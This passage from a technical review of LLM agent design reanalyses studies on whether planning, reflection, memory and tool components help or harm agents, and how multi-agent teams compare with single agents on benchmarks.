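| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, planning probably does harm, but the harm may be tiny, since the 95% interval runs from −0.055 to −0.003. Memory's value is not clearly different from zero.

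A Shapley value averages a component's effect over combinations of the other components, including ones a developer may never use. Half of the 16 combinations to which planning can be added lack tools, and nobody would build an agent without tools for this task. A developer who already has a working agent needs to know the effect of adding planning to that agent, and the Shapley value can even have the opposite sign from that effect.

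### How much of the pattern survives ten seeds

Liu writes that five of six expansions of the tools-only agent made it significantly worse, but the paper's table of ten-seed results lists ten expansions, six of them with p-values below 0.05. All ten have lower averages than the tools-only agent. After Holm's correction for ten comparisons, only two remain significant, and each adds both planning and structured reasoning.

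The ten-seed scores also change the account of individual components. In four comparisons of the same agent with and without memory, the differences range from −0.006 to +0.007, so memory had essentially no effect in this setting. Planning still lowered the score in all three possible comparisons. With one seed, the drop shrank from 0.080 to 0.017 as structured reasoning and then reflection were added to an agent with tools, but with ten seeds it grew from 0.011 to 0.050. The data support the claim that planning hurts this small model, but provide little evidence about which other components make the harm worse.

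Results from a single seed are especially unreliable for interactions because each interaction estimate combines several noisy scores. Liu highlights cases in which a component changes from harmful to helpful. Structured reasoning lowered the score by about 0.07 when added to tools alone, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. The 0.094 gain depends on a score of 0.254 for the four components together. Over ten seeds, that combination averaged 0.170, the lowest score in the table.

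The largest interaction Liu found also shrinks with more seeds. With one seed, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the tools-only score by about 0.07. If these effects added up, the agent would have scored 0.145 with both, but it scored 0.271. With ten seeds, the expected score is 0.175 and the actual score is 0.220, so the surplus falls from about 0.126 to 0.045. Liu calls this result exploratory.

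### Harmful components or clashing components?

Liu defines cross-component interference as any case in which adding a component lowers the score. Although the name suggests that components clash, the definition also covers a component that lowers the score by the same amount whichever other components are switched on.

To see which is happening, Liu fitted two statistical models to the 32 single-seed HotpotQA scores. The simpler one, in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount, explains 91.6% of the variation. Adding a term for every pair of components raises this to 93.7% but makes the model worse at predicting the score of a combination left out of the fit. Liu concludes that the interference is mainly additive, so a developer can assess components independently. This contradicts Liu's advice elsewhere in the paper that no ranking of individual components can be reliable because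 their effects change sign. The additive account fits the evidence better.

However, most of the 91.6% comes from the tool block, whose presence alone explains 86%, according to a recalculation from the published scores. The fixed effects of the other four components explain about two-fifths of what remains, and the rest is some mixture of interactions and noise. One run of 100 questions per combination is not enough to separate the two. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that planning is harmful on average, but only weak evidence for or against clashes between components.

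The tool block's large effect is hard to interpret because the block also tells the model how to submit an answer. Agents with the block averaged 0.204 on HotpotQA and agents without it averaged 0.043, but some of the difference must come from answers that never reached the scoring program, as Liu acknowledges.

The same flaw probably affects a control for prompt length. Liu replaced real components with meaningless text of equal length and got an F1 of about 0.03. Agents without tools scored about the same, so the meaningless text seems to have replaced the tool block too. A better control would keep the tool block and replace only the other components.

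A more serious problem is that the bare model must have scored zero on GSM8K. Shapley values add up to the difference between the full set's score and the bare model's, and here they add up to 0.24, exactly the full set's score. Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 models gives 84.5% for the same model on GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Liu's best combination reached 43%, about half of that.

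The two set-ups differ, but a model that can solve most of these problems would not fail all 100 unless something else was wrong. The most likely causes are the rules for submitting an answer and the limit of 256 tokens per step. The gap between three components and five may therefore reflect which instructions interfered least with submitting an answer, rather than which ones helped with the maths. All the combinations failed at problems the model could solve with a plain prompt and a few examples.

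Small changes in the prompt also affect the results a great deal. In a preliminary test, the score of tools plus planning differed by 62% between the best and worst block orders. When Liu reworded the templates, tools alone still beat the full set in all three versions, by 3%, 20% and 13%, but the ranking of the combinations changed considerably.

### Can a developer add components one at a time?

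Greedy selection starts with the best single component, keeps adding whichever other one helps most, and stops when no addition helps. It needs far fewer tests than a full factorial experiment. It can fail when two components help only as a pair, because neither would be added alone.

Greedy selection, which adds one component at a time, finds the best combination on GSM8K according to the scores in Liu's paper. Tools alone score 0.22, adding reflection raises this to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning gives 0.43, the highest score of all. These scores contradict Liu's claim that every addition to tools lowers accuracy, which would make greedy selection stop at 0.22. Greedy selection also finds the best score in the single-seed HotpotQA results at both 8B and 70B. Starting with all five components and removing them one at a time does nearly as well. On the 8B model it stops at 0.271,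 compared with 0.284 for tools alone.

Liu's other argument against greedy selection concerns diminishing returns, where a component helps less when more components are already present. In 183 of 325 comparisons (56%), the component helped more instead. About half the comparisons would come out that way if the components had fixed effects and the scores contained random error. The 95% interval, from 43% to 66%, includes one half, so Liu does not claim that the rate differs from chance.

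### The same test on other models

The gap between the best combination and the full set of components narrowed with larger models, but Liu ran each of these tests only once and did not try every combination on every model.

| Model, HotpotQA F1, one seed | Tools alone | Best combination tested | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.218 |
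| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.369 | 0.441 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

With the 70B model, 14 of the 15 ways to add components to the tools beat tools alone, compared with none with the 8B model. The full set still scored 0.069 below the best combination at 70B, but that difference is not significant (p = 0.13).

Liu's broadest claim is that in every setting some smaller combination matched or beat the full set. With five components there are 31 smaller combinations, so this would usually be true even if the extra components were harmless. If the 16 combinations with tools were equally good and each score had a random error of 0.04, the typical spread between seeds at 8B, the best of the other 15 would beat the full set by 0.07 on average, which is the gap observed at 70B. Scores on the same questions share some of their error, so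 chance would produce a somewhat smaller gap, but choosing the best combination after seeing the scores could still explain much of the 70B result. The 8B result on HotpotQA is more trustworthy because it still holds, though barely (p = 0.046), without the seed on which tools alone first scored highest.

The effect disappears on Claude Haiku 4.5, where eight combinations, with anywhere from one to five components, all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Liu says that memory lowered the score by 5%, but that would be about 0.02, several times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Liu also interprets the flat results as a milder form of interference, but a component that doesn't change the score is redundant. It still uses tokens on every call. A test with four steps per run can't show whether stronger models in general remove the problem.

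### Swapping modules instead of adding them

Researchers can also use Shapley values to judge how good a module is, rather than whether to include it. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that always has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, each of which is a separate call to a language model. Each module runs on either Llama-3-8B, the default, or another model, and the paper tests all 16 combinations. Its benchmark, CapaBench, has more than 1,500 tasks in seven areas, including shopping, maths, theorem proving and robot control.

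Replacing all four modules improved on the original agent in 55 of 63 cases across nine replacement models and seven areas. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the replacement, success rose from 1% to 61% on operating-system tasks and from 5% to 85% on theorem proving.

Ticket ordering, where the agent has to find flights that suit two people's calendars, was one of the exceptions. Replacing all four modules with the much larger Llama-3-70B cut success from 19.94% to 1.59%. The Shapley values attribute the drop to the action module (−0.275), while the larger model's reasoning module contributed +0.089. Using the small model for actions and the large one for reasoning would probably have improved the agent.

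For each area, Yang and colleagues also assembled an agent from the modules with the highest Shapley values, whichever models they came from. On ticket ordering it scored 67.18%, against 62.85% for the best agent built on one model. It also scored higher on shopping, navigation and theorem proving. On robot control and operating-system tasks, it matched the agent built entirely on Claude. On maths, however, it scored lower than Qwen2.5-32B on its own, at 83.8% against 86.6%.

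The maths result shows a limit of the method. A module's Shapley value measures how well it works alongside modules run by Llama-3-8B or by its own model, which may not predict how it works with modules run by a third model. The choice of original model also matters. With GPT-3.5 as the original model instead, pairs of replacement models kept the same order 92% of the time for reasoning but only 58% for reflection, where chance would give 50%.

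A better module can also make an agent worse until other modules improve too. On algebra, replacing only the planner with Claude's lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, though Yang and colleagues describe this as an improvement. Replacing the action module as well raised the rate to 63.2%, and replacing the reasoning module too raised it to 78.0%. All of these agents have a planner, so the experiment can't show whether an agent needs one.

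### Crossing memory with reasoning

*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which modules for memory, reasoning and reflection share fixed interfaces, so that changing one doesn't require rewriting the others. Its main test, DeliveryBench, is a simulated city where the agent works as a food courier for an hour, choosing orders, keeping its scooter charged and trying to deliver on time. The score is hourly profit in dollars, averaged over three runs.

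The basic agent has a running log of recent events and no added method for reasoning or reflection. ReAct, the most common addition, makes the model alternate between written reasoning and actions. The researchers combined it with five richer memories, ranging from a searchable database to evolving lists of lessons, and with two kinds of reflection. With Self-Refine, the agent criticises each decision before acting on it, and Reflexion carries written lessons from failed attempts into later ones.

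| Configuration | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 21.54 | 13.73 |
| ReAct with running log | 30.39 | 31.53 |
| ReAct with ChatDB memory | 40.92 | 10.96 |
| ReAct with Dynamic Cheatsheet memory | 53.17 | 28.62 |
| ReAct with SimpleMem memory | 33.98 | 30.38 |
| ReAct with MemoryBank memory | 44.47 | 22.75 |
| ReAct with OpenClaw memory | 55.19 | 22.84 |
| ReAct with running log and Self-Refine | 32.74 | 15.87 |
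| ReAct with running log and Reflexion | 40.54 | 32.93 |

With GPT-5, every addition beat the basic agent, and the best configuration made more than two and a half times as much profit for about 20% more in model costs. Gemini 3 Flash also gained clearly from ReAct, but adding any of the five richer memories then lowered its profit, and Self-Refine halved it. Choosing one of these memories based on GPT-5's results would therefore have made the Gemini agent less profitable. With only three runs each, the small differences mean little, but drops from 31.53 to 10.96 and 15.87 are hard to dismiss as noise.

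The results for Qwen3.5-27B are a better example of how greedy selection can fail than any in Liu's paper. The basic agent made $28.89 an hour. Chen and colleagues tried four reasoning methods with the running log, and all four lowered profit, to between $18.57 and $26.38. With MemoryBank, which stores raw events, summaries and general lessons, the same four methods made between $33.99 and $41.71. A developer who tested reasoning first would have rejected every method and never reached the best agents. The researchers did not report MemoryBank without a reasoning method, which a full factorial experiment would have included, so the memory might have done as well or better on its own.

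The pairing did not carry over to a smaller model of the same family. With Qwen3.5-9B and a method that writes a full plan first, all four richer memories tested lowered profit. It also did not carry over to another kind of task. On ten short grid-world puzzles, the 27B model with step-by-step reasoning solved five with the running log and two with MemoryBank. Ten puzzles are too few to prove that MemoryBank does harm, but the results show no sign of the large gain seen in the delivery task.

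Chen and colleagues base much of their account of how modules combine on results from GPT-5 mini, but those results are unreliable. In the main text, adding MemoryBank to ReAct raises the model's profit from $8.54 to $30.67, but in the appendix it lowers profit from $12.64 to $7.49. The appendix also gives the same twelve profits for GPT-5 mini as for Qwen3.5-9B, which suggests a copying error.

Training can affect which modules suit a model. The researchers trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on deliveries. The first, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, made $5.62 with ReAct and the running log, but between $4.03 and $5.02 with three richer memories. The second, which learned during training to summarise its own history every eight actions, made $5.83 with the log and between $6.57 and $8.27 with the same three memories. A plausible explanation is that the second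 copy had practised using condensed notes. As in the older machine-learning systems whose parts adapted to each other's errors, the adaptation came from training.

### Agents in which every component helped

Developers of several recent agents found that removing any one major component lowered performance. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports an average score of 83.1 for the full agent, and between 73.4 and 79.5 when any one of three components was removed. The full agent also scored best in every domain. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a robot completed 47% of its tasks with all components and 35% to 41% with any one of four groups of components removed. Removing any of four components from the research agent in *YouRA* (2026) significantly lowered its score, but the differences were too uncertain to show which component mattered most.

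These results come from removing one component at a time from finished systems, so they can't show whether a simpler design with two or three fewer components would do as well. The developers also had reason to discard anything useless before publishing. But the results do rule out the idea that a full set of components is generally worse than a smaller one, since removing a component made each of these agents perform worse.

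The results for planning are very different when it is more than a paragraph of instructions. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces published biology software and then runs ablations on it, which takes about 45 minutes. Merging its separate planner and executor into one agent reduced success from 88.9% to 65.4% and raised the cost by 55%, because the merged agent struggled to manage its context. Liu's agents had four steps, which left little to plan, and one model had to follow the planning instructions and carry out the task in the same text.

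A component can also be worth adding for its effect on the worst runs. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, gave an existing coding agent a small set of additions for writing the input files of a geology simulator, including a search of the documentation, a page of standing notes and a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file. On easier tasks, the plain agent was already close to the best possible score. On harder ones, the average rose only from 0.720 to 0.789, but the spread between runs shrank about sixteenfold, mainly because the agent no longer submitted empty or broken files.

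Which component helped depended on the simulator. For a fluid-dynamics program that needs many files, the check for missing files produced the gain. For a molecular simulator, the agent's files were usually complete but contained wrong values, and the notes and the search helped.

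## When do planning, reflection and memory each help or harm?

Planning harmed Liu's four-step agents but helped the agent that reproduces biology software. To predict whether a component will help or harm a particular agent, a developer has to know how the component works and what it depends on.

### Planning

An agent without a plan picks whichever next action looks best. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) calls this a step-wise greedy policy and tests it on questions that require several steps through a database of facts. The agent knew what each move would lead to, so missing information can't explain its mistakes. Its accuracy still fell quickly as the number of steps grew. Keeping several candidate paths open didn't prevent the decline, but looking further ahead slowed it.

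In *HiAgent*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of planning on Tyreworld, a simulated tyre change that usually takes more than 20 steps. GPT-4 Turbo completed 10% of the tasks within 30 steps when it chose one action at a time, and 40% when it first wrote down a subgoal and then worked towards it. Judging by the round percentages, there were probably only about ten tasks, so the gain may be only three tasks. However, the share of goals the agent met also rose, from 39% to 67%, and it needed about six fewer steps on average.

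A planner has to put the steps in the right order, and older models were bad at this even when the request stated every requirement. *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents Through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PDoctor, a program that turns a set of ordering rules into a request in plain English. The agent gets one dummy tool for each action and has to call every tool once. PDoctor compares the order of the calls with the rules, so nobody has to judge the plan. With three to five actions per request, agents built on GPT-3.5 made errors in 54% to 62% of cases and agents built on GPT-4 in 22% to 36%. Ji and colleagues set the limit of an agent's planning ability at a success rate of 20%. GPT-3.5 agents reached that limit at about four actions and GPT-4 agents at about eight. When the requests also included times and durations, all the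 agents reached it by five actions.

More than 90% of the errors involved putting actions in the wrong order, but that figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the test left agents little else to get wrong. PDoctor's tests with altered requests are more informative. Replacing individual words fixed between 28% and 50% of the sampled errors, and only 4% to 13% remained after every change of wording, topic and sentence structure. PDoctor counts an error as fixed if the agent succeeds on any of several new versions, which exaggerates the effect of wording. Even so, many errors seem to have had little to do with the logic of the task.

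A plan can also be wrong because the agent wrote it too early. *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that had to find the colour of a picture frame bought from an online shop in November 2022. After seeing only the first screen, GPT-4 planned to open "the order from November 2022", but the customer had placed three orders that month. An agent that follows such a plan rigidly may open the wrong order and stop, while one that replans after every setback may never complete a plan.

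The researchers tried to avoid both problems by having their agent generate and store alternatives before each action, in case the action turns out to be wrong. If the result doesn't fit the current subtask, the agent returns to the earlier page and tries a stored alternative. It rewrites the plan only when it has no alternatives left. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, this agent succeeded 23.5% of the time after up to seven rounds, compared with 19.8% for one that planned, acted and revised its plan after a failure. It revised its plan less often (0.64 times per task instead of 2.03) but took more actions in its last attempt (about 7 instead of 4.5).

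Another agent, which searched through possible actions and could also go back, reached 22.7%. So most of the gain probably came from being able to go back, whether or not the agent had prepared alternatives in advance. Going back works on a website, where an agent can reload an old page, but not when an action is irreversible.

An agent can revise a plan without correcting the mistaken assumption in it. In another run, the agent planned to type an order number, a reason and a refund amount into separate fields of a contact form, but the form had a single box for the whole message. After the attempt failed, the agent wrote a new plan with a more detailed reason and the exact amount, but it still planned to use separate fields.

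If an agent can know most of what it needs at the start, planning everything in advance may take less computation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes an experiment with tools for looking up and processing data. An agent that wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary was as accurate as one that reasoned again before every action, and it used between a third and half as many tokens. The tasks were well defined, which is the most favourable case for an early plan.

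Planning helps most when a bad first step is hard to undo and the agent already knows enough to avoid it. It helps less on short tasks, where it may use up the turn the agent needed to repeat a failed call. But the number of steps matters less than how much early choices restrict later ones.

### Reflection

Reflection can turn wrong answers into right ones, but it can also do the reverse. Suppose an agent's first answer is right with probability *p*. The reviewer, which may be the same model, objects to a right answer with probability *a*, the false-alarm rate, and the revision then breaks the answer with probability *b*. A right answer therefore survives with probability 1 − *ab*. The reviewer detects a wrong answer with probability *d*, and the revision repairs it with probability *r*, so a wrong answer becomes right with probability *dr*. Adding the two cases gives:

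new success = p(1 − ab) + (1 − p)dr

Suppose a reviewer objects to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and in each group half of the objections lead to a revision that breaks a right answer or repairs a wrong one. The reviews then break 10% of the right answers and repair 30% of the wrong ones. An agent that was right 60% of the time improves to 66%, while one that was right 90% of the time drops to 84%. The reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, but the second agent has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to repair.

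Review helps only if *p* is below *dr*/(*ab* + *dr*), which is 75% here. If the rates stay the same, each round of review brings the better agent's success rate closer to 75%, from 90% to 84% to 80%. The recovery equation applies again, with *ab* as the error rate and *dr* as the recovery rate. To help an agent that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer has to repair wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones. At 95.5%, the required ratio is 21 to 1.

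In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer questions, review their own answers and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Wrong options on that test often look relevant, so the request to reconsider may have pushed the model towards one of them.

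Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues showed that the gains depended on stopping the review as soon as the answer matched the correct one. In the formula, this sets *a* to zero, so the reviewer can't do harm. GPT-4 then rose to 97.5% on GSM8K, but this method requires already having the correct answers, in which case the agent isn't needed.

Another reported gain from self-correction was due to a poor first prompt. Self-correction had raised a model's score on a constrained writing task from 44 to 67, but the self-correction prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put that explanation in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it.

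#### What has changed since 2023

Newer models do benefit from reviewing their own work on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic problems, difficult reasoning questions, expert exam questions and word games. Pooled across the models, self-correction improved the results on every benchmark. Their counts of answers that changed from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, give the two products in the formula directly:

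| Model and test | Right answers broken (*ab*) | Wrong answers repaired (*dr*) | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic problems | 0% | 74% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, logic problems | 6% | 50% | 34.6% → 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 3.5% | 25% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 38% | 20% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
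| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam | 77% | 12% | 11.0% → 13.5% |

In the logic problems, a model must find true and false values that satisfy a long formula. Finding them is hard, but the model can check a proposed answer clause by clause, so it rarely mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. Within the reasoning benchmark, the models also gained more on the types of question whose answers are easier to check.

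The last row shows that self-correction can raise a model's score even when the model reviews its own answers badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three-quarters of its right answers on the expert exam to wrong ones, yet its score rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. A developer who added self-correction because of that gain might see scores fall on easier questions, where the model has more right answers to lose. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare self-correction with using the same number of model calls on fresh attempts, so some of the gains may come from trying again and not from the criticism.

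In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on review in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. A reviewer that objects almost every time does little to separate good clues from bad ones. Developers can detect this problem by counting revisions, without knowing the correct answers.

The formula assumes that a model repairs an error only after detecting it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured the two abilities separately and found that a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% when asked to try again. Evidently a model can change a wrong answer without recognising that it was wrong, so measuring the product *dr* directly, by comparing answers before and after the review, is safer than multiplying separate estimates. Telling the model where it had located its own error cut the share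 it corrected from 29% to 13%.

The most accurate model in that experiment, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, corrected the smallest share of its errors, about 17%. That figure is uncertain because the model made few errors. One likely reason for the low share is that the errors a strong model still makes are the difficult ones. If the pattern is general, reviewing a better agent's answers will correct fewer errors and put more correct answers at risk of being changed to wrong ones.

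The wording of the request matters too. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), models abandoned correct answers mostly because the prompt told them they had been wrong, not because it criticised their reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned none of their correct answers when the prompt criticised the reasoning without saying they had been wrong. But with 20 correct answers per model, the true rate could still be above 10%.

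Even recent models have trouble telling a real problem from a harmless one. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models results from a deliberately flawed simulator and asked them to choose the best of four designs for a system that runs language models. The flaw changed which design was best in half of the 58 problems. Each model then reviewed its choice and named any flaw that it thought mattered. Over three repetitions of the problems, the review led GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 choices and make 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but made 15 new errors.

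Hwang and colleagues found that the review often had more effect on how readily a model rejected the simulator's advice than on how well it judged that advice. A developer who asks for a stricter review should therefore expect *a* and *d* to rise together. Harmful revisions matter less if the agent produces several answers, revises each one and takes a vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that the other answers can then outvote a single spoiled one.

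#### Reflecting after a failure, and before one

Agents also reflect on actions, which can fail because a tool fails. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected faults such as timeouts and incomplete responses into simulated office, travel and shopping tasks. A ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). A Reflexion agent, which also reflects on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and made 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for the ReAct agent. Gupta concludes that simpler agents hold up better under stress and that reflection may amplify faults.

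The counts are too small to establish this. The 95% interval for the gap in recovery runs from about 3 points in Reflexion's favour to 31 points in ReAct's. The differences in overall success are even smaller, at one run in 80 with the original wording of the requests and three in 80 with Gupta's heaviest rewording. The idea is plausible for timeouts, since the agent usually just has to try again. But testing it would take a larger experiment, preferably one that separates faults a retry can fix from faults that require a different approach.

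*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more general worry that reflection comes too late, when the damage may be permanent and the failed attempts are already in the agent's context. It has a model criticise the plan before the agent acts on it. To guide the criticism, the researchers compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and drew up a short list of common mistakes, such as not checking an answer against every condition in the question. If the agent gets stuck, it can write a new plan, which goes through the same review.

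Adding PreFlect to an existing agent that used GPT-4.1 raised its success rate from 46.1% to 58.2% on 165 tasks from the general-assistant benchmark GAIA. Two methods of reflecting afterwards each reached 49.7%. PreFlect's gain was similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with a second kind of agent. Each figure seems to come from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gains.

The reviewer objected to 74% of the plans. The agent solved 46% of the tasks without review, so many of the plans it objected to would probably have worked. A high false-alarm rate does little harm here, presumably because a revised plan is usually still workable and nothing irreversible has happened yet. In the formula, *a* is high but *b* is low.

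The gain on easy tasks depended mostly on being able to replace the plan later. On the 53 easiest tasks, the original agent solved 30, an agent with a reviewed plan it couldn't replace solved 29, and the full version solved 38. On the 26 hardest, the same three agents solved 5, 9 and 10, so a good initial plan helped there even when the agent couldn't replace it. These numbers are small, but they fit the evidence on planning.

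### Memory

Many agents store records of past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is correct, but the agent will imitate a wrong one just as closely. If the agent then stores its own wrong output, the memory contains another bad example for later tasks.

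The experiment used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 or 180 examples and worked through more than a thousand tasks. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records:

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
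| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third did about the same. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with a correct example and 10% of the time with a wrong one. It starts with only correct examples, but 40% of its first new records are wrong, and these cause further failures. If it keeps storing everything, both the share of correct records and its success rate eventually settle at 20%. If it stores only its successes, its success rate stays at 60%.

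The researchers got the best results in the table by using the correct answers to decide what to store, so these results call for the same caution as the old gains from self-correction. An agent in use would need a person or a reliable test to make that decision. Storing what the language model approved helped with health records, but with driving, the agent still did worse than it had with its original examples.

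Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had led to poor results. When they judged the results against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model was the judge, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge removed good records. A poor judge therefore does harm both by letting in bad records and by removing good ones.

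Old records can also become irrelevant. To simulate this, the researchers grouped similar tasks together, so that the agent met one kind after another. With careful selection of records, the agent performed about as well as it had when the tasks were mixed. However, the old records in this test were still correct for their original tasks. Records can also become false, as when a stored password has since been changed, and such a record may match a new task perfectly and still be wrong.

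In HiAgent, by contrast, memory helps. It works within a single task, where the problem is usually too much information rather than false information. When the agent finishes a subgoal, a model replaces the detailed record of actions and results with a short summary. The agent can retrieve the details later. Across five kinds of long task, this method raised the average success rate from 21% to 42% and shortened the context by 35%. The agent also took 3.8 fewer steps and 19% less time.

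Nearly half of the average gain came from Tyreworld, where success rose from 10% to 60%. In Gripper, which involves moving objects between rooms, success stayed at 50%, although the context was half as long. The improvement in progress across all the tasks is highly significant, so the overall benefit is real, even if the claim that success "doubled" is based on only a few successes.

Subgoals alone had already raised success on Tyreworld to 40%, so the memory added the last 20 points. Subgoals alone also made the context 13% longer than the original agent's, but with the memory added, it was 26% shorter than the original's. The two modules help each other, since the subgoals mark where the agent can safely put details aside.

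HiAgent may have done better partly because it made fewer impossible moves. After 20 steps in a block-stacking task, the simulator could still carry out more than 80% of HiAgent's actions, but fewer than 10% of the original agent's. The contents of the memory also mattered. When Hu and colleagues replaced the summaries with the agent's latest observation, success on Tyreworld fell from 60% to 30%, which is lower than with subgoals and no memory. Success was 50% when the agent could not retrieve old details.

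A developer considering a memory should therefore ask who checks the records before the agent imitates them, and whether the agent can recover what a summary leaves out. The size of the store matters less. When records were deleted based on both their past results and how often they were used, the health-records agent did better with 248 records than it had with 1,012.

### Better on one measure, worse on another

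Whether a combination of modules helps can depend on what the developer measures. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, a ReAct agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55 of 100 questions correctly, got 16 wrong and left 29 unanswered. When PreFlect added Self-Refine, which has the agent criticise its own work, right answers rose by seven to 62 and wrong ones by eight to 24. This is an improvement for a user who can easily check the answers, but not for one who will act on them unchecked.

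Total cost can also rise while the cost per solved task falls. PreFlect raised the cost of running GAIA with GPT-4.1 by about 18%, from $46.31 to $54.48, but the agent solved 96 tasks instead of 76. The cost per solved task therefore fell slightly, from 61 to 57 cents.

Dividing an agent into modules can also affect speed and quality differently. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026) compared a single GPT-4o agent with a system that had separate programs for planning, execution and memory. Both completed all their tasks. With few distractors, the single agent scored higher on all five quality measures, including 8.1 against 7.1 out of 10 for entering the right values into tools. As the number of distractors rose from 6 to 25, the single agent's running time more than tripled, from 71 to 231 seconds, while the divided system's rose by 38%, from 189 to 260 seconds.

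Sompalle interprets this as evidence in favor of separate modules at scale. But the single agent was still faster with 25 distractors, and the divided system would overtake it only if the trend continued. Each configuration was tested on only 15 tasks, so the small differences in quality may be noise. Both designs had a 100% success rate, which shows why success rate alone isn't enough to choose between two designs.

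An agent can also become less predictable while its average accuracy stays the same. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers to the multiple-choice reasoning questions, its accuracy changed by only half a point, but 26% of its answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in almost equal numbers. A user who had learned which questions the agent could handle would have had to relearn this after the review step was added.

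A reviewer can raise average success while lowering consistency. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half its tasks and 20% on the other half. Adding the reviewer that makes 10% of right answers wrong and corrects 30% of wrong ones changes these rates to 87% and 42%, so the average rises from 57.5% to 64.5%. But the chance of succeeding three times in a row on a randomly chosen task falls from 43% to 37%, because the agent is less reliable on the tasks it used to do well.

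## When does dividing a task among several agents help or harm?

Several agents can work at the same time, and none of them has to read through the others' searches and failed attempts. The drawback is that short messages are each agent's only way to learn what the others have found.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off by giving a single agent and four kinds of team the same tasks, tools and prompts. The 2026 version covers six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which leaves 260 configurations.

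### Four kinds of team on six benchmarks

In the independent design, three agents work alone, and the program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds. In the decentralised design, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid design has an orchestrator but also lets the agents send some messages directly to each other.

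| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
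| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

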